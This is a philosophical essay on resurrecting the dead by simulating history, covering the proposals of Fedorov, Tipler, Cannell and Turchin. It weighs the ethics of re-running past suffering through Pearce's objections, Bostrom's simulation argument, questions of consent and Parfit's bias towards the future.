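# Re-running past suffering to recreate the dead

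## How a simulation of the past is meant to bring back the dead

Technological resurrection is the idea that a future civilisation could return dead people to life by scientific means. A few writers have proposed simulating the past on a computer in such detail that the people who lived then reappear, and then copying their minds out. A simulation run for this purpose is a *resurrection simulation*. A *re-run* is one simulation of a single past life, including its experiences. A *second life* is the good life that the recovered person receives after the simulated death.

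Other ways of bringing back the dead need something that most of the dead did not leave behind. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* goes through the known proposals, starting with the least demanding. Cryonics, the freezing of a body after death, requires a preserved brain. Digital immortality, the recording of data about oneself for a later reconstruction, works best for people who prepared for it while alive. A farmer who died in 1650 left no preserved brain and few records, so the remaining hope is to produce the farmer's mind again in the way the world first produced it.

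### Fedorov and Tipler

The ambition to raise the dead is older than computers. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, held that this was work for the living, which he called the common task. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces his project to the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century and stresses that Fedorov saw resurrection as a duty to the ancestors more than an object of faith. *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (Prisco, 2015) reproduces passages in which Fedorov wants humanity to learn to direct every molecule and atom, gather the scattered particles of the dead and rebuild their bodies as they had been. Since some of those particles might have dispersed across the solar system, the task would also take people into space.

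The American physicist Frank Tipler argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that the universe will collapse into a final state, the Omega Point, and that the computing capacity of intelligent life will grow without limit on the way there. Computers near the end could emulate the dead, by which Tipler means simulate them perfectly. Even if every record of a person had vanished, they could do this by running every possible human state. Quantum theory limits the information that a bounded region can hold, and Tipler's figures put the limit for a human body at about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits. The number of possible human states is therefore finite, at most about 10 raised to the power 10⁴⁵, and a large enough computer could run them all. These states would include every dead person at the moment of death, so nobody would have to work out the life that led there. Turchin and Chernyakov note that the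 computing power of one visible universe falls short of this, and that nobody yet knows how the universe will end. The science writer John Horgan dismissed the theory as untestable speculation. In the interview *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler replies that it follows from the known laws of physics.

### Cannell's constrained simulation

A resurrector without unlimited computing power has to narrow the search, and the obvious way is to use history. In *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Cannell suggested running part of the earth's history forwards in a computer while forcing it to agree with all the evidence recovered. Cannell expected most of that evidence to come from scanned brains and the future internet. The simulation would bring people back to the extent that it retraced what happened, down to their thoughts, memories and emotions.

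There are two technical objections. The first is that simulating a century of human lives seems hopeless when nobody can forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead. Cannell replies that predicting the exact future of a chaotic system is hard, but the resurrector is simulating the past, and some of its states are already known. The simulation only has to find likely paths through those known points and fill in the detail between them. The second objection is that rewinding history would require the exact state of every atom on earth and of every photon that has left it. Cannell accepts that this is true of a brute-force reversal, but says the data that specify a human mind are tiny by comparison. The simulated world also needs no more detail than its inhabitants can observe, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. Even so, simulating history up to 2012 would take about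 a hundred billion virtual brains.

The answer to the weather objection works better for public events than for private ones. Evidence can keep a simulation consistent with a battle or a published book, but between two surviving letters a simulated person's thoughts might drift far from the original's, with no record to correct them. Cannell accepts that accuracy varies, improving as the simulation approaches the present and becoming exact at the point where there is a brain scan to match.

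### Turchin's procedure

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on life extension and existential risk, turned the idea into a sequence of steps. He differs from Fedorov mainly on what has to be saved. In a talk also titled *You only live twice* (2019), Turchin says that Fedorov thought the key was to use the same atoms, but that the key is more likely information, above all the pattern of connections in the brain. On this view, death is the loss of that information, and resurrecting someone means reconstructing it.

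Edith Marlow, an invented example, was a bookbinder who died in 1893 at fifty-one. For her last nine years she had trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder that causes attacks of stabbing pain in the face. Four letters to her brother survive, along with a line in a parish register and a grave from which an archaeologist could take DNA.

In *You Only Live Twice* (2019), Turchin considers several ways to reconstruct a mind from such traces. An AI could adjust a general model of a human mind until it behaved like Edith, but with so little data the result would be rough, like a very advanced chatbot. It could extrapolate from her writings, as a language model continues a text, but that needs far more text than four letters. It could treat her mind as an unknown function and try to deduce it from inputs and outputs, but such problems are notoriously hard to compute. Or it could simulate her whole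 life, starting from her DNA and early surroundings and checking the outcome against the letters. Turchin recommends simulating the whole life when much of the data is missing, as it is for nearly everyone who has died.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. *Collect traces.* A future AI gathers all available data about the past: written sources, photographs and video, internet archives, DNA, brain scans and whatever a much finer archaeology can dig up. It might begin with the appearance of writing, around 3000 BC, or with the early twentieth century, when records become dense.
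2. *Simulate history.* The AI starts from known initial conditions and steers towards known end points. Homer, in Turchin's example, has to write the *Iliad*. The AI may also work backwards from outcomes. People who left almost no trace become background figures, as in a video game, or receive random traits.
3. *Record each mind at death.* Whenever somebody dies in the simulation, the AI saves the state of that person's mind. At the end it holds approximate models of most of the people who ever lived.
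4. *Move the minds to an afterlife.* The saved minds wake in a second simulation, which at first may resemble the heaven of their religion. The AI gradually explains where they really are and improves their minds so that they can cope with the new world.

Edith would grow up again among simulated parents and neighbours, learn her trade, fall ill, write her letters and die. She would then begin a second life in surroundings her church had taught her to expect. Turchin also wants the simulation to skip moments of unbearable suffering, which raises its own difficulties. He thinks the resources of one solar system would be enough, even for a version with biological bodies in a physical setting.

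Turchin argues that simulating all of humanity is more efficient than simulating one person, such as the bookbinder Edith. Her life involves her brother, her customers, her doctor and the people they deal with, so a simulation made only for her would contain hundreds or thousands of other people, and most of the work of simulating them would be wasted. In a shared simulation, the same evidence can also help reconstruct many people. If the AI learns that a town had a tower, it learns something about every citizen's memories, and a letter from Edith to her brother narrows down what both their minds could have been like. The method relies more on computing power than on very high intelligence, and Turchin considers an AI of that kind both easier to build and safer. He also calls the method "morally effective", since everybody gets a chance of resurrection. Tipler reaches the same conclusion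 from physics. People who interact become entangled in the quantum sense, so restoring one person's exact quantum state would require restoring the people around her too.

This choice also determines how much suffering the AI re-runs. If it recovers Edith by simulating everyone, it re-runs the wars, plagues and famines of the whole period as well as her neuralgia.

Gaps in the records remain, and Turchin reckons that uncertainty about the past increases exponentially with distance in time. He proposes filling the gaps with a quantum random generator and letting the rest of the simulated life develop around the result. Suppose that a man's surname was either Smith or Simpson and nobody knows which. If quantum events split the world into branches, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics has it, then Smith comes back in half of the branches and Simpson in the other half. In another universe,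 where the dead man was called Simpson, another civilisation does the same, so both men are brought back across the two universes. If there are no other universes, the dead man's friends get an approximation of him and he himself may gain nothing. The scheme therefore helps only as far as its physics is right, and Turchin treats it as an addition to the simulation and good records as the safer course.

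### Where the suffering enters

*Fidelity* is how closely the recovered mind matches the person who died. For Edith, high fidelity means a mind shaped by nine years of illness. Pain made her dread cold wind, and it may have ended friendships and changed what she believed about God. Hardly any of this is in the letters. To recreate Edith as she was in 1893, an AI needs those nine years, and if no document supplies them, it can produce them by having someone live through them.

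Turchin quotes an online commenter, MakoYass, who objects to the idea of assembling a finished mind directly, without simulating the life that produced it. MakoYass argues that real people's traits result from the lives they led and do not vary independently. A generator that ignored real histories would mostly produce people with "inconsistent memories, personalities that don't accord with their experiences", and skills they had never practised. MakoYass adds that most of the lives in question were pretty miserable. Turchin says that if an AI could predict a person's later states of mind without running the earlier ones, simulating humanity would be unnecessary. If it cannot, Turchin accepts that a more faithful copy requires more suffering, and that a person who wants an exact copy must go through all the suffering of the original life again.

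The AI may also have to run the past more than once. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, describes a process of trial and error in which the simulated life is compared with the real one, and if the person picks the wrong college, you "Tweak some parameters and reroll." A re-run that fails to match the records, so that the AI has to try another, is a *draft*. Say that Edith's brother invited her to Canada and that she refused in a letter of 1891. A re-run in which she accepts is a draft, but the AI finds this out only when the simulation reaches 1891, after the simulated Edith has had seven years of neuralgia. A hundred such drafts would contain seven hundred years of the illness and recover nobody. Because the simulation includes the whole population, each draft of Edith might also be a draft of everyone she knew. Steering towards known end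 points, as Turchin proposes, should reduce the number of drafts. But the AI can steer a life only as far as it can predict where that life is heading, and the more it can predict, the less it needs to run the life at all.

The moral problem is usually called *mindcrime*, which means wronging conscious beings who exist inside a computation, for example by making them suffer. In the talk, Turchin defines it more narrowly as the "unnecessary suffering of simulated minds". Someone who thinks Edith cannot come back without her illness will say that repeating it is necessary, and so not mindcrime by Turchin's definition. The broader definition leaves open whether necessary suffering can wrong her too.

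### Two assumptions

All of this assumes that a simulated person is conscious. If the Edith in the computer feels nothing, the re-run neither hurts nor revives anyone. Turchin and Chernyakov explicitly assume that the same computation produces the same experience whether it runs on a brain or a computer, though they call the nature of felt experience an unsolved question. Tipler goes further and says that a perfect emulation of a thing is that thing, because no experiment could tell them apart. Others disagree, and *Very accurate ancestor simulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects many of their objections to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no computation can reproduce the human mind. Turchin's physical version, with living brains on a staged earth, would avoid this difficulty but require far more resources.

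The debate also assumes that a close enough copy of a dead person *is* that person. Turchin holds that a copy is the same person as the original if it could not find out, from inner experience alone, that it was the copy. Cannell similarly holds that identity lies in the pattern and comes in degrees. The first commenters under Cannell's post disputed his view. One argued that someone can believe in uploading, where a single causal process carries the pattern from brain to computer, without believing that a mind survives if it is destroyed and a separate process later happens to produce the same pattern. Cannell answered that a file of bits carries no tag recording its history, so two identical mind-files are the same mind. Another commenter asked how good a copy has to be, and whether one should expect to experience being a slightly different copy slightly less, or not at all.

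That question is hardest for people like Edith. Tipler's best argument for identity is that two systems in the same quantum state are indistinguishable even in principle, but four letters and a DNA sample can never determine a quantum state. He also has a looser argument for imperfect copies. Because the body constantly replaces its matter, and the brain stores only fragments of what happened and fills in the rest, he argues that a copy need only match the original as closely as a person matches themselves from day to day. A mind inferred from a handful of documents could easily fall short of that standard too. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish similarity from identity. The similarity of two minds could be measured, at least in principle, but nobody can currently measure whether my copy will be me, and philosophers remain divided over it. The moral argument about re-runs mostly proceeds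 as if both assumptions were true, but any comparison of the options has to account for the chance that they are false.

The worry is that, if these claims are true, bringing Edith back this way would put her through her nine years of agony again. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the opposite, that people who suffered as she did are the ones who should get to live again, this time in good conditions.

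## The view that past suffering must never be re-run

Some people would refuse to re-run a life like Edith's however good her second life might be. The fullest case for refusing comes from David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures. He made it while addressing whether we are living in a simulation.

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) calls a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind an *ancestor-simulation*. A technologically mature civilisation could run so many that simulated people would vastly outnumber the people of the original history. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost every civilisation dies out before reaching maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor-simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

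Pearce predicts in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* that once our descendants have abolished suffering, they will never bring it back. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that we live in an ancestor-simulation, which would mean that they either brought suffering back or never abolished it. Pearce replies under number 35 of HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of answers to his critics. He first doubts that a digital computer could be conscious, and suggests that a unified mind may depend on quantum effects in organic brains. He then puts that doubt aside and asks whether beings who could recreate our history, including its pain, would ever choose to.

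### Pearce's case

"Running an ancestor-simulation" sounds like a research project, so Pearce replaces the phrase with a list of what a faithful simulation would contain, including Auschwitz, AIDS, torture, slavery, child abuse and witch-burning. Hardly anyone would find the act attractive under that description. He writes that someone who announced a terrorist attack and called it an ancestor-simulation would be "locked up, not given a research grant." Because copying a simulation is easy, a civilisation that could stage an atrocity once could repeat it any number of times. The simulators would also deceive everyone inside about the world they lived in.

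Pearce asks why anyone would choose to replay all the pain in history when nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache. He compares this with how we treat illness. We care for people with brain damage or genetic diseases, and try to cure them, but we do not set out to create more people with those conditions.

A separate argument is that, unless computing power is infinite, every simulated past takes the place of some other simulated world. Pearce asks why anyone would pick a mediocre or terrible world over "the greatest number of maximally valuable paradises". Lyons (2013) argues in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* that a society that accepted Pearce's philosophy would have a moral duty not to simulate our era, and might even have a duty to fill its computers with as many blissful people as it could.

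Pearce's last argument is about the character of the simulators. He considers the ability to understand what it is like to be somebody else part of intelligence, though intelligence tests leave it out. Failing to grasp another creature's experience is therefore, in his view, an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one. As our descendants become more intelligent, they should better understand what it was like to be burned as a witch or to spend a whole life in a veal crate. He finds it inconceivable that anyone with an inkling of such experiences would set out to create them.

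This is the weakest of Pearce's arguments. If intelligence includes empathy by definition, then very intelligent beings will be empathetic, but the beings who own the computers may not be intelligent in that sense. They could also understand pain without minding it, as a skilled torturer does. Pearce admits that ever-widening compassion sounds utopian given the historical record, but he replies that reflexive cynicism is itself a defect of minds shaped by natural selection. That may be true, but it is no reason to expect such compassion.

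### Whether a ban could hold

Even if Pearce is right about nearly all advanced beings, a few exceptions could re-run past suffering. Bostrom considers the possibility that all advanced civilisations come to recognise an ethical prohibition on ancestor-simulations because the simulated people would suffer, but he has two doubts about it.

The moral doubt is that "it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral". Most people think it is very good that humanity exists, despite its history. Pearce answers that our confidence in the value of existing life comes less from impartial reflection than from status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already the case. He thinks people partly inherit this bias. He may be right about the bias, but a belief can have a biological cause and still be true. Pearce would need a further argument to show that most past lives were not worth living.

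Bostrom doubts that moral agreement would be enough, since a civilisation would also need some way of stopping members who disagreed. His estimates suggest this would be difficult. Simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Even on the higher figure, the simulation would take a millionth of a second. A resurrector who needed a million drafts before one matched the records would put the whole of humanity through its history a million times in about a second, leaving an inspector very little time to notice.

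*The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 essay by Rick Searle on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, offers a reply to this. Searle argues that a civilisation unable to stop rogue members from running such simulations would also be unable to control its destructive technologies, and would probably not last. Any civilisation that survived long enough to face the problem would therefore be able to enforce a ban. But a civilisation could last a very long time by strictly preventing engineered plagues while being careless about private simulations. A plague may destroy it, whereas a private simulation would only use some of its electricity, since all the victims are inside the computer.

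A ban on resurrection simulations would also be harder to enforce than a rule against cruelty for entertainment, which mostly restrains people who know that what they want is shameful. People who believed they were bringing back their grandparents might think that obeying the ban meant abandoning them.

### When the aim is to bring the victims back

The simulators Pearce attacks act out of curiosity or for amusement, and he suggests that some might enjoy "running snuff movies". He also considers a kindly superbeing that might replay as many lives as possible for the sake of the good in them, since most people value their lives despite everything. Pearce answers that such a being could create better lives from scratch, but this would not satisfy a resurrector, who wants particular people back rather than good lives in general.

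Pain may be more necessary for resurrecting someone than for satisfying historical curiosity. Searle tests ancestor-simulations against the criteria that American committees apply to research on live animals. The research must be capable of producing new information, teach something that no alternative could, matter scientifically and socially, and treat the animals humanely. He imagines someone in the far future who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg, and asks why the simulated soldiers should actually feel the saw taking off a limb. The enthusiast would lose nothing if they only appeared to feel it. But a resurrector who left out the pain might bring back a different man. A resurrection simulation might therefore pass the test about alternatives, which a simulation made out of historical curiosity fails, but it would still fail the test of humane treatment.

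Redescription also has less force against a resurrector. "Cutting open a child's chest with a knife" is a true description of heart surgery that leaves out the reason for it, and "recreating Auschwitz" leaves out the reason in the same way. Redescription is still useful, because anyone who proposes to resurrect all of humanity by Turchin's method should be able to say plainly that simulated guards will murder simulated prisoners again, and then justify it. Pearce's complaint about deception applies in full. Edith cannot know that she is in a simulation, because she would then live differently and the re-run would no longer match her life. The AI in Turchin's scheme tells her the truth only after she has died.

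The toothache example shows that nobody wants past pain for its own sake, but people may still accept it for a sufficient reward, just as they choose painful dentistry. Edith might agree to another nine years of neuralgia if a thousand good years followed, while her neighbour might refuse far less pain for the same reward. Nobody can ask them beforehand, because the resurrector does not have Edith's mind until the re-run is over, and by then she has already been through the illness again. The simulation includes the whole population, so it would also include everyone who would have refused.

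Failed re-runs are even harder to defend. A woman in one suffers as Edith did but is not Edith. The resurrector could give her a second life too, but it would still have created a new person and put her through years of agony, which Pearce says nobody would do to a child.

His point about opportunity cost applies even if the simulator has good motives. A resurrector has to hold that the dead have a stronger claim on the computer than happy people who have never existed. But the argument has little to do with suffering, since it counts equally against re-running a pleasant, ordinary life if something better could run in its place. It would also matter less as computing became more plentiful. It is a reason to do other things first, but it cannot support a rule that past suffering must never be re-run.

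Empathy could make a being more or less willing to re-run past suffering. A being that fully understood what it was like to burn as a witch would also understand what the woman lost by it, and might want to give her something back. It might well be more inclined to attempt a resurrection than a less empathetic being. But it would also know exactly how terrible the suffering was, and would surely look for a method that involved less of it before re-running any.

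In his medical comparison, Pearce approves of caring for sick people who already exist and disapproves of creating new sick people, so much of this depends on whether the resurrected person is the one who died. If the recovered Edith is the woman who died in 1893, bringing her back resembles a treatment, though an appalling one. If she is only a very good copy, the resurrector has made a new person and given her trigeminal neuralgia. The original Edith gets nothing, and everything Pearce says about recreating horrors applies. A resurrector who is unsure about personal identity has to accept some risk of making a new person suffer without bringing anyone back.

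One can also argue for refusal even if the simulator is neither cruel nor idle. Edith is dead and in no pain. A re-run would create nine years of agony for a person who never agreed to it, to give her a benefit that she does not miss. People do sometimes act for the good of someone who cannot consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but that patient, unlike Edith in a re-run, does not feel the pain.

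### Whether our own suffering is evidence

Pearce ends by reversing his critic's argument that if we live in a simulation, our descendants cannot have abolished suffering. He argues that the suffering we see is "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run simulations containing conscious people. If they never do, we are probably not living in one.

The suffering in our history could be evidence that we are not living in a re-run of it. A faithful simulation would contain exactly as much suffering as the original, so the inference depends on whether anyone would choose to run one. A civilisation with a happy past would have no moral reason against replaying it. Our past has been horrible, so decent descendants would leave it alone, and the worse our history looks, the less likely it is that anyone has chosen to repeat it.

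One reply to Pearce is that we know nothing about what such advanced beings would want. He answers that if their motives are unfathomable, we have no reason to expect them to pick, from the immense range of things they could do, an activity that appeals to a few humans in the early twenty-first century. This is a fair answer, but beings with unfathomable motives might also lack the empathy that he relies on elsewhere.

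Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, defends the inference more fully. Facal argues that only a cooperative species could build such simulations, and that cooperation requires concern for one's partners. That concern tends to spread, so a society's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it considers, grows over time. As evidence, Facal cites falling rates of homicide and death in war, the abolition of slavery and legal torture, and the extension of rights to women, minorities and, to some degree, animals. Facal concludes that a civilisation far older than ours would probably include simulated people in its circle and would not inflict widespread suffering on them. But all this evidence comes from a single species, and humans still keep calves in crates. A wide moral circle might also include the dead, as Fedorov's did.

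Facal also considers a lone deviant who runs a simulation against everyone else's wishes, and replies that one person would probably lack the resources to simulate a universe. That may be true, but on Bostrom's estimates one large computer is more than enough to simulate human history. Facal answers the suggestion that our suffering might serve some greater good by saying that the simulators could have used inhabitants who feel nothing. Someone trying to recreate the dead could not do this if the feelings are part of what has to be recovered.

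The main reply to Pearce comes from Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019). In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, they accept that most benevolent AIs would not simulate a past full of suffering, but argue that the remaining simulations would then be run by indifferent or evil AIs. Someone who sees children dying of cancer should therefore conclude that whoever is running the world, if anyone is, does not care much about suffering. The chance that we are in a simulation would fall, but perhaps only from 99.999 to 99.9 per cent. The paper adds that the simulators need not be our descendants. In a large enough universe, many kinds of civilisation could simulate beings like us, and an ethical decision by our descendants would not bind the others.

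These illustrative percentages can be checked with Bostrom's formula. If simulated and real histories contain about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is *R*/(*R* + 1), where *R* is the average number of ancestor-simulations for each real history. A share of 99.999 per cent requires about 100,000 simulations for each real history, and a share of 99.9 per cent requires about 1,000. So in this example the kind AIs would have run 99 of every 100 simulations, and their abstention still makes almost no difference to the share. To bring it below a half, the remaining simulators would have to run an average of fewer than one simulation for each real history. Pearce therefore needs abstention to be nearly universal, because a few simulators running many simulations would be enough for Turchin and colleagues.

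Nobody has a good estimate of *R*. Facal admits that the reduction in probability cannot be quantified. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, gives a 20 per cent chance that ethical objections will keep us from creating simulated worlds. He lists five possible outcomes and assigns each an equal probability. A commenter on the post objected that dividing up the possibilities differently could produce almost any number.

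Some philosophers of religion draw the opposite conclusion from the same suffering. Dainton, in *Natural evil*, considers a person who is certain that a perfectly good God exists but cannot explain why such a God would permit earthquakes and childhood cancer. If imperfect simulators made our world, they are to blame for these things, so for this believer the amount of suffering makes a simulation more likely. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that some theists are committed to this conclusion, though he expects them to find it unpalatable. Dainton's believer is comparing a simulation with a world that God made directly, where so much pain would be very surprising, while Pearce compares it with a world that nobody designed, where natural selection would be expected to produce pain.

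A resurrection simulation does not fit easily into either side of the dispute over selection. According to *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024), if we live in a simulation, the badness of the world would appear to reflect "intentional cruelty or callous disregard". A resurrector might be guilty of neither. Turchin and colleagues list resurrection simulations among the most probable kinds of simulation. Nine years of neuralgia would feel the same to the patient whether the simulator was cruel, indifferent or trying to save them, or did not exist.

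They also think a resurrection simulation might need to run only once if it is done correctly. If every civilisation resurrected its dead in a single attempt and nobody ran any other simulations, *R* would be 1 and the chance of being in a simulation would be one half. If each success took a hundred drafts, about 98 per cent of all people would be living in drafts.

Pearce's inference therefore cannot help settle whether re-running the past is wrong, because its premise is that decent beings would refuse to do it. If a good enough second life could justify the pain, decent beings might re-run it, and our suffering would be much weaker evidence that nobody is simulating us.

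## The view that a long good afterlife justifies the re-run

Cannell does not deny that simulating the past would recreate "a huge amount of suffering". *Resurrection through simulation* gives two reasons for doing it anyway. The first is that people have always suffered a great deal, yet very few would rather not exist. The second is that the pain in a past life is finite, while the second life could be so long and joyful that the pain "may not add up to much". Cannell also speculates that the contrast with the old life might make the new one feel even better at first.

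A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for very accurate simulations of the past reaches the same conclusion. Its author suggests running history backwards or treating the pain as something that has already happened, and relies on Cannell's comparison if neither works. The author warns that people who settle for a lesser evil often overlook an option with no evil, but concludes that here the suffering is necessary and would be small compared with the happiness of countless people over a possibly infinite time.

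A proposal posted on LessWrong in 2015 would provide an afterlife without trying to recreate anyone who has died. Its author imagines future people simulating new individuals in worlds like ours and moving each of them, at death, into a long and pleasant afterlife with the people they had lost. The builders would do this partly for their own sake, because if most people with lives like ours are in simulations that end in heaven, we are probably in one too. Building such simulations should therefore make us more confident of an afterlife. As an illustration, the author suggests that someone who puts the chance of being in a simulation at 4 per cent might raise it to 50 when humanity switches the first ones on, and to 95 once most of them are producing simulations of their own. A critic in the comments objected that building simulations cannot turn an unsimulated world into a simulated one.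 The author replied that building them would still be evidence about which kind of world we live in, even if it had no effect on which kind it is.

The problem with this scheme is that the new people would suffer partly to reassure their makers. Their worlds would have to contain about as much pain as ours, or they would tell us little about our own situation. But the idea of guaranteeing an afterlife is useful. The author imagines laws that set a minimum length of afterlife for everyone simulated, and under such a law the women in Edith's failed drafts would get second lives too.

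### Whether the sum works

Cannell explains why few people would rather not exist by saying that "Evolution culls existential pessimists." If that is right, people would want to go on living whether or not their lives were good for them, so their wanting to is poor evidence either way. Wanting to go on living is also different from wanting to start again. When Edith at fifty decides that she would rather live than die, she is comparing her remaining years with no more life at all. Her past attacks are over whatever she decides. A re-run would repeat them all, and she could sensibly want to see next spring without wanting to relive the last eight years.

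The argument from size looks stronger. Nine years of neuralgia is less than one per cent of a second life lasting a thousand years, and about a thousandth of one per cent of one lasting a million. Some people hold, however, that no amount of happiness can make up for pain this bad. The pain also comes first, so the civilisation that re-runs Edith's illness might collapse or lose interest before she has had much of her thousand years. The Forum post admits that an endless heaven would need some way to escape the end of the universe.

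Appealing to the length of the afterlife also justifies too much, because a long enough afterlife would outweigh any torture, including torture that someone added for fun. A defender therefore has to say what the pain is needed for, and the answer is that it brings back Edith in particular. One commenter under Cannell's post asked why that justifies the suffering, when the same computer could give the thousand years to a new person who never had to suffer. Cannell replied that we care about some people more than others: ourselves most, then our families, then people we have known or who resemble us. On this view, creating a new person "who we value somewhat less" could be a worse choice than bringing back a dead grandmother, even though she has to suffer first.

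A little algebra shows how much depends on that preference. Let *V* be the value of the second life, whoever gets it, and let *P* be the amount by which the bad in Edith's re-run exceeds the good. Let *w* be how much more the resurrector cares about Edith than about a new person. Caring more about her presumably means caring more about her pain as well as her happiness, so bringing her back is better only if

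*w*(*V* − *P*) > *V*.

If the second life is worth a thousand good years and the re-run is bad enough to cancel ninety of them, *w* has to be more than about 1.1. If the re-run cancels nine hundred, *w* has to be more than 10. A longer second life brings the threshold closer to 1, but the threshold stays above 1 while *P* is positive. So even a very long afterlife cannot justify re-running a life that was bad on balance unless the resurrector also prefers that person to a stranger. If the first life was good on balance, *P* is negative and no such preference is needed. Edith had forty-two years before her illness, so she might be in that group, but a child who died slowly of burns at six is probably not. The formula also omits the suffering in any failed drafts the AI makes before it gets Edith right.

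It is normal to prefer particular people. Turchin points out that society looks after the terminally ill, although it would be much cheaper to create healthy children instead. One of Cannell's commenters argued that if only total happiness mattered, there would be nothing wrong with a death as long as an equally happy person replaced the one who died. But the terminally ill already exist, and another commenter objected that whoever builds the minds is choosing between two new minds, one of which happens to be modelled on somebody who used to exist. The reply was "I would rather live in a future afterlife that has my grandparents in it". That is an honest reason for the grandchild to want the re-run, but the grandparents would have to go through their lives again.

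### Consent to what, and when

The defence would be much stronger if Edith agreed to the re-run. Nobody can ask her, so a resurrector would have to guess whether she would accept another nine years of neuralgia in order to live again. She may well have wanted to live again, since her church taught her to expect it, but that is no evidence that she would accept the neuralgia, because the resurrection her church promised was one in which the pain was over. Similarly, a man who signs up for cryonics consents to being revived without consenting to have his cancer a second time.

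Turchin acknowledges that not everybody will share the "amor fati view" that an exact copy requires, even if the reward is immortality in something like paradise. *Amor fati*, the love of one's fate, is Nietzsche's phrase for wanting nothing in one's life to be different. Many people who would like to live for ever do not feel that way about their lives.

Someone alive today who has read Turchin could leave written permission for a future AI to re-run her life, pain included, which would be better evidence of consent than anything the AI has from Edith. But she can only consent to the pain she knows about, and the worst may come in her last month. Consent to medical research also normally includes the right to stop, which a person inside a re-run cannot use because she does not know she is in one. If the simulated Edith cried out in 1889 that she would give anything for it to end, the AI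 would have to carry on, because the original Edith could not make it stop either.

Turchin has a partial solution for a different method, in which a random generator assembles minds directly. The wish to be resurrected could be one of the generator's settings, so the AI would never create a mind without it. A simulated life has no such setting, because whether Edith would agree to go through her illness again depends on what the illness did to her, and the AI learns that only at the end.

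The resurrector could ask Edith after she wakes up. Suppose she hears what has happened and says she is glad. There is a respectable argument for accepting her judgment. Most of us think it is permissible to have children, who have agreed to nothing and will certainly suffer, partly because most children turn out to be glad they were born. The resurrector could claim to rely on Edith's future attitude in the same way.

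She might simply be glad to be alive, though, or she might think that the nine years were worth it, or that the AI was entitled to put her through them. A sailor who survives a shipwreck can be delighted to be alive and still want the owner prosecuted for sending out a rotten ship. By the time Edith gives her verdict, the AI's improvements to her mind may also have changed how she thinks about the re-run, so her first answer, before any improvements, would count for more.

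### Parfit's operations

Even that first answer would be a poor guide, because people mind suffering less once it is over. Derek Parfit illustrates this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case called "My Past or Future Operations". He imagines that he is in hospital for surgery that is safe and always works. The surgeons need the patient's cooperation, so they cannot use an anaesthetic, but afterwards they make the patient forget the pain. Parfit wakes up and cannot remember whether he has had his operation. The nurse tells him that he either suffered through a ten-hour operation yesterday or will suffer through a one-hour operation later today. He hopes that he had the ten-hour operation, even though that would mean more agony in his life as a whole. Experiments have since found the same bias towards the future in other people.

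Suppose somebody could explain everything to Edith in 1883, the year before her illness began, and offer her a thousand good years in return for having the illness twice. She might well refuse, because the pain is still ahead of her. If the AI instead runs her life without asking and wakes her after her death, she has the same thousand years ahead but the pain is behind her. She may then approve of the bargain she would have turned down, even though the only difference is that the pain is over.

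Edith might also have approved if the illness had lasted eighteen years. The main difficulty with relying on approval afterwards is that if she would approve however much she had suffered, her approval cannot show that the suffering was justified.

Unlike Parfit's patient, who has forgotten the pain, Edith would remember hers, and such memories can be terrible in themselves. Some of the revived would surely say that the suffering had not been worth it. An answer given in advance can also be distorted, because people discount distant things, and in 1883 the neuralgia is close while most of the thousand years are far away. But in 1883 both the pain and the reward are still to come, so Edith would at least have to weigh them against each other, whereas afterwards she would have only the reward left to think about.

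Parfit also noticed that we do not have this bias about the people we love. He imagines being an exile who hears that his mother is dying and will be in great pain for several months. He then learns that she did suffer for months but is already dead. It would be little comfort to him that her pain is in the past. A resurrector is in a similar position. Edith may be able to dismiss her nine years once they are over, but it does not follow that the people who put her through them can do the same.

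### What people say about reliving their lives

Nobody can put the question to Edith, but researchers have asked living people similar ones. The World Database of Happiness' *Wished other life* lists a study in Edmonton, Canada, that measured people's willingness to relive life exactly the same. The participants were retired white people aged 65 or over, so they are a poor guide to Edith, who died at fifty-one, and a worse one to the many people in history who died as children. Like the revived Edith, though, they were looking back on their lives.

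Single moments are easier to study than whole lives. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a study of such moments by three psychologists. According to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022), which relays his account, the psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing, how long it would last, and whether they would skip to the end if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for instance, would blink and find the tea made. On average, people chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking hours. critter.blog calculates that this amounts to 23 years of an average American adulthood. That figure means 23 years' worth of waking hours, or about 15 calendar years.

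In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives two reasons to doubt that people skipped activities only because they were impatient for the next one. First, people in a smaller study skipped a similar amount when looking back over their day, when they no longer had anything to be impatient for. Second, happier people skipped less, whereas happy and unhappy people should skip about equally often if everyone were just ranking one activity against the next.

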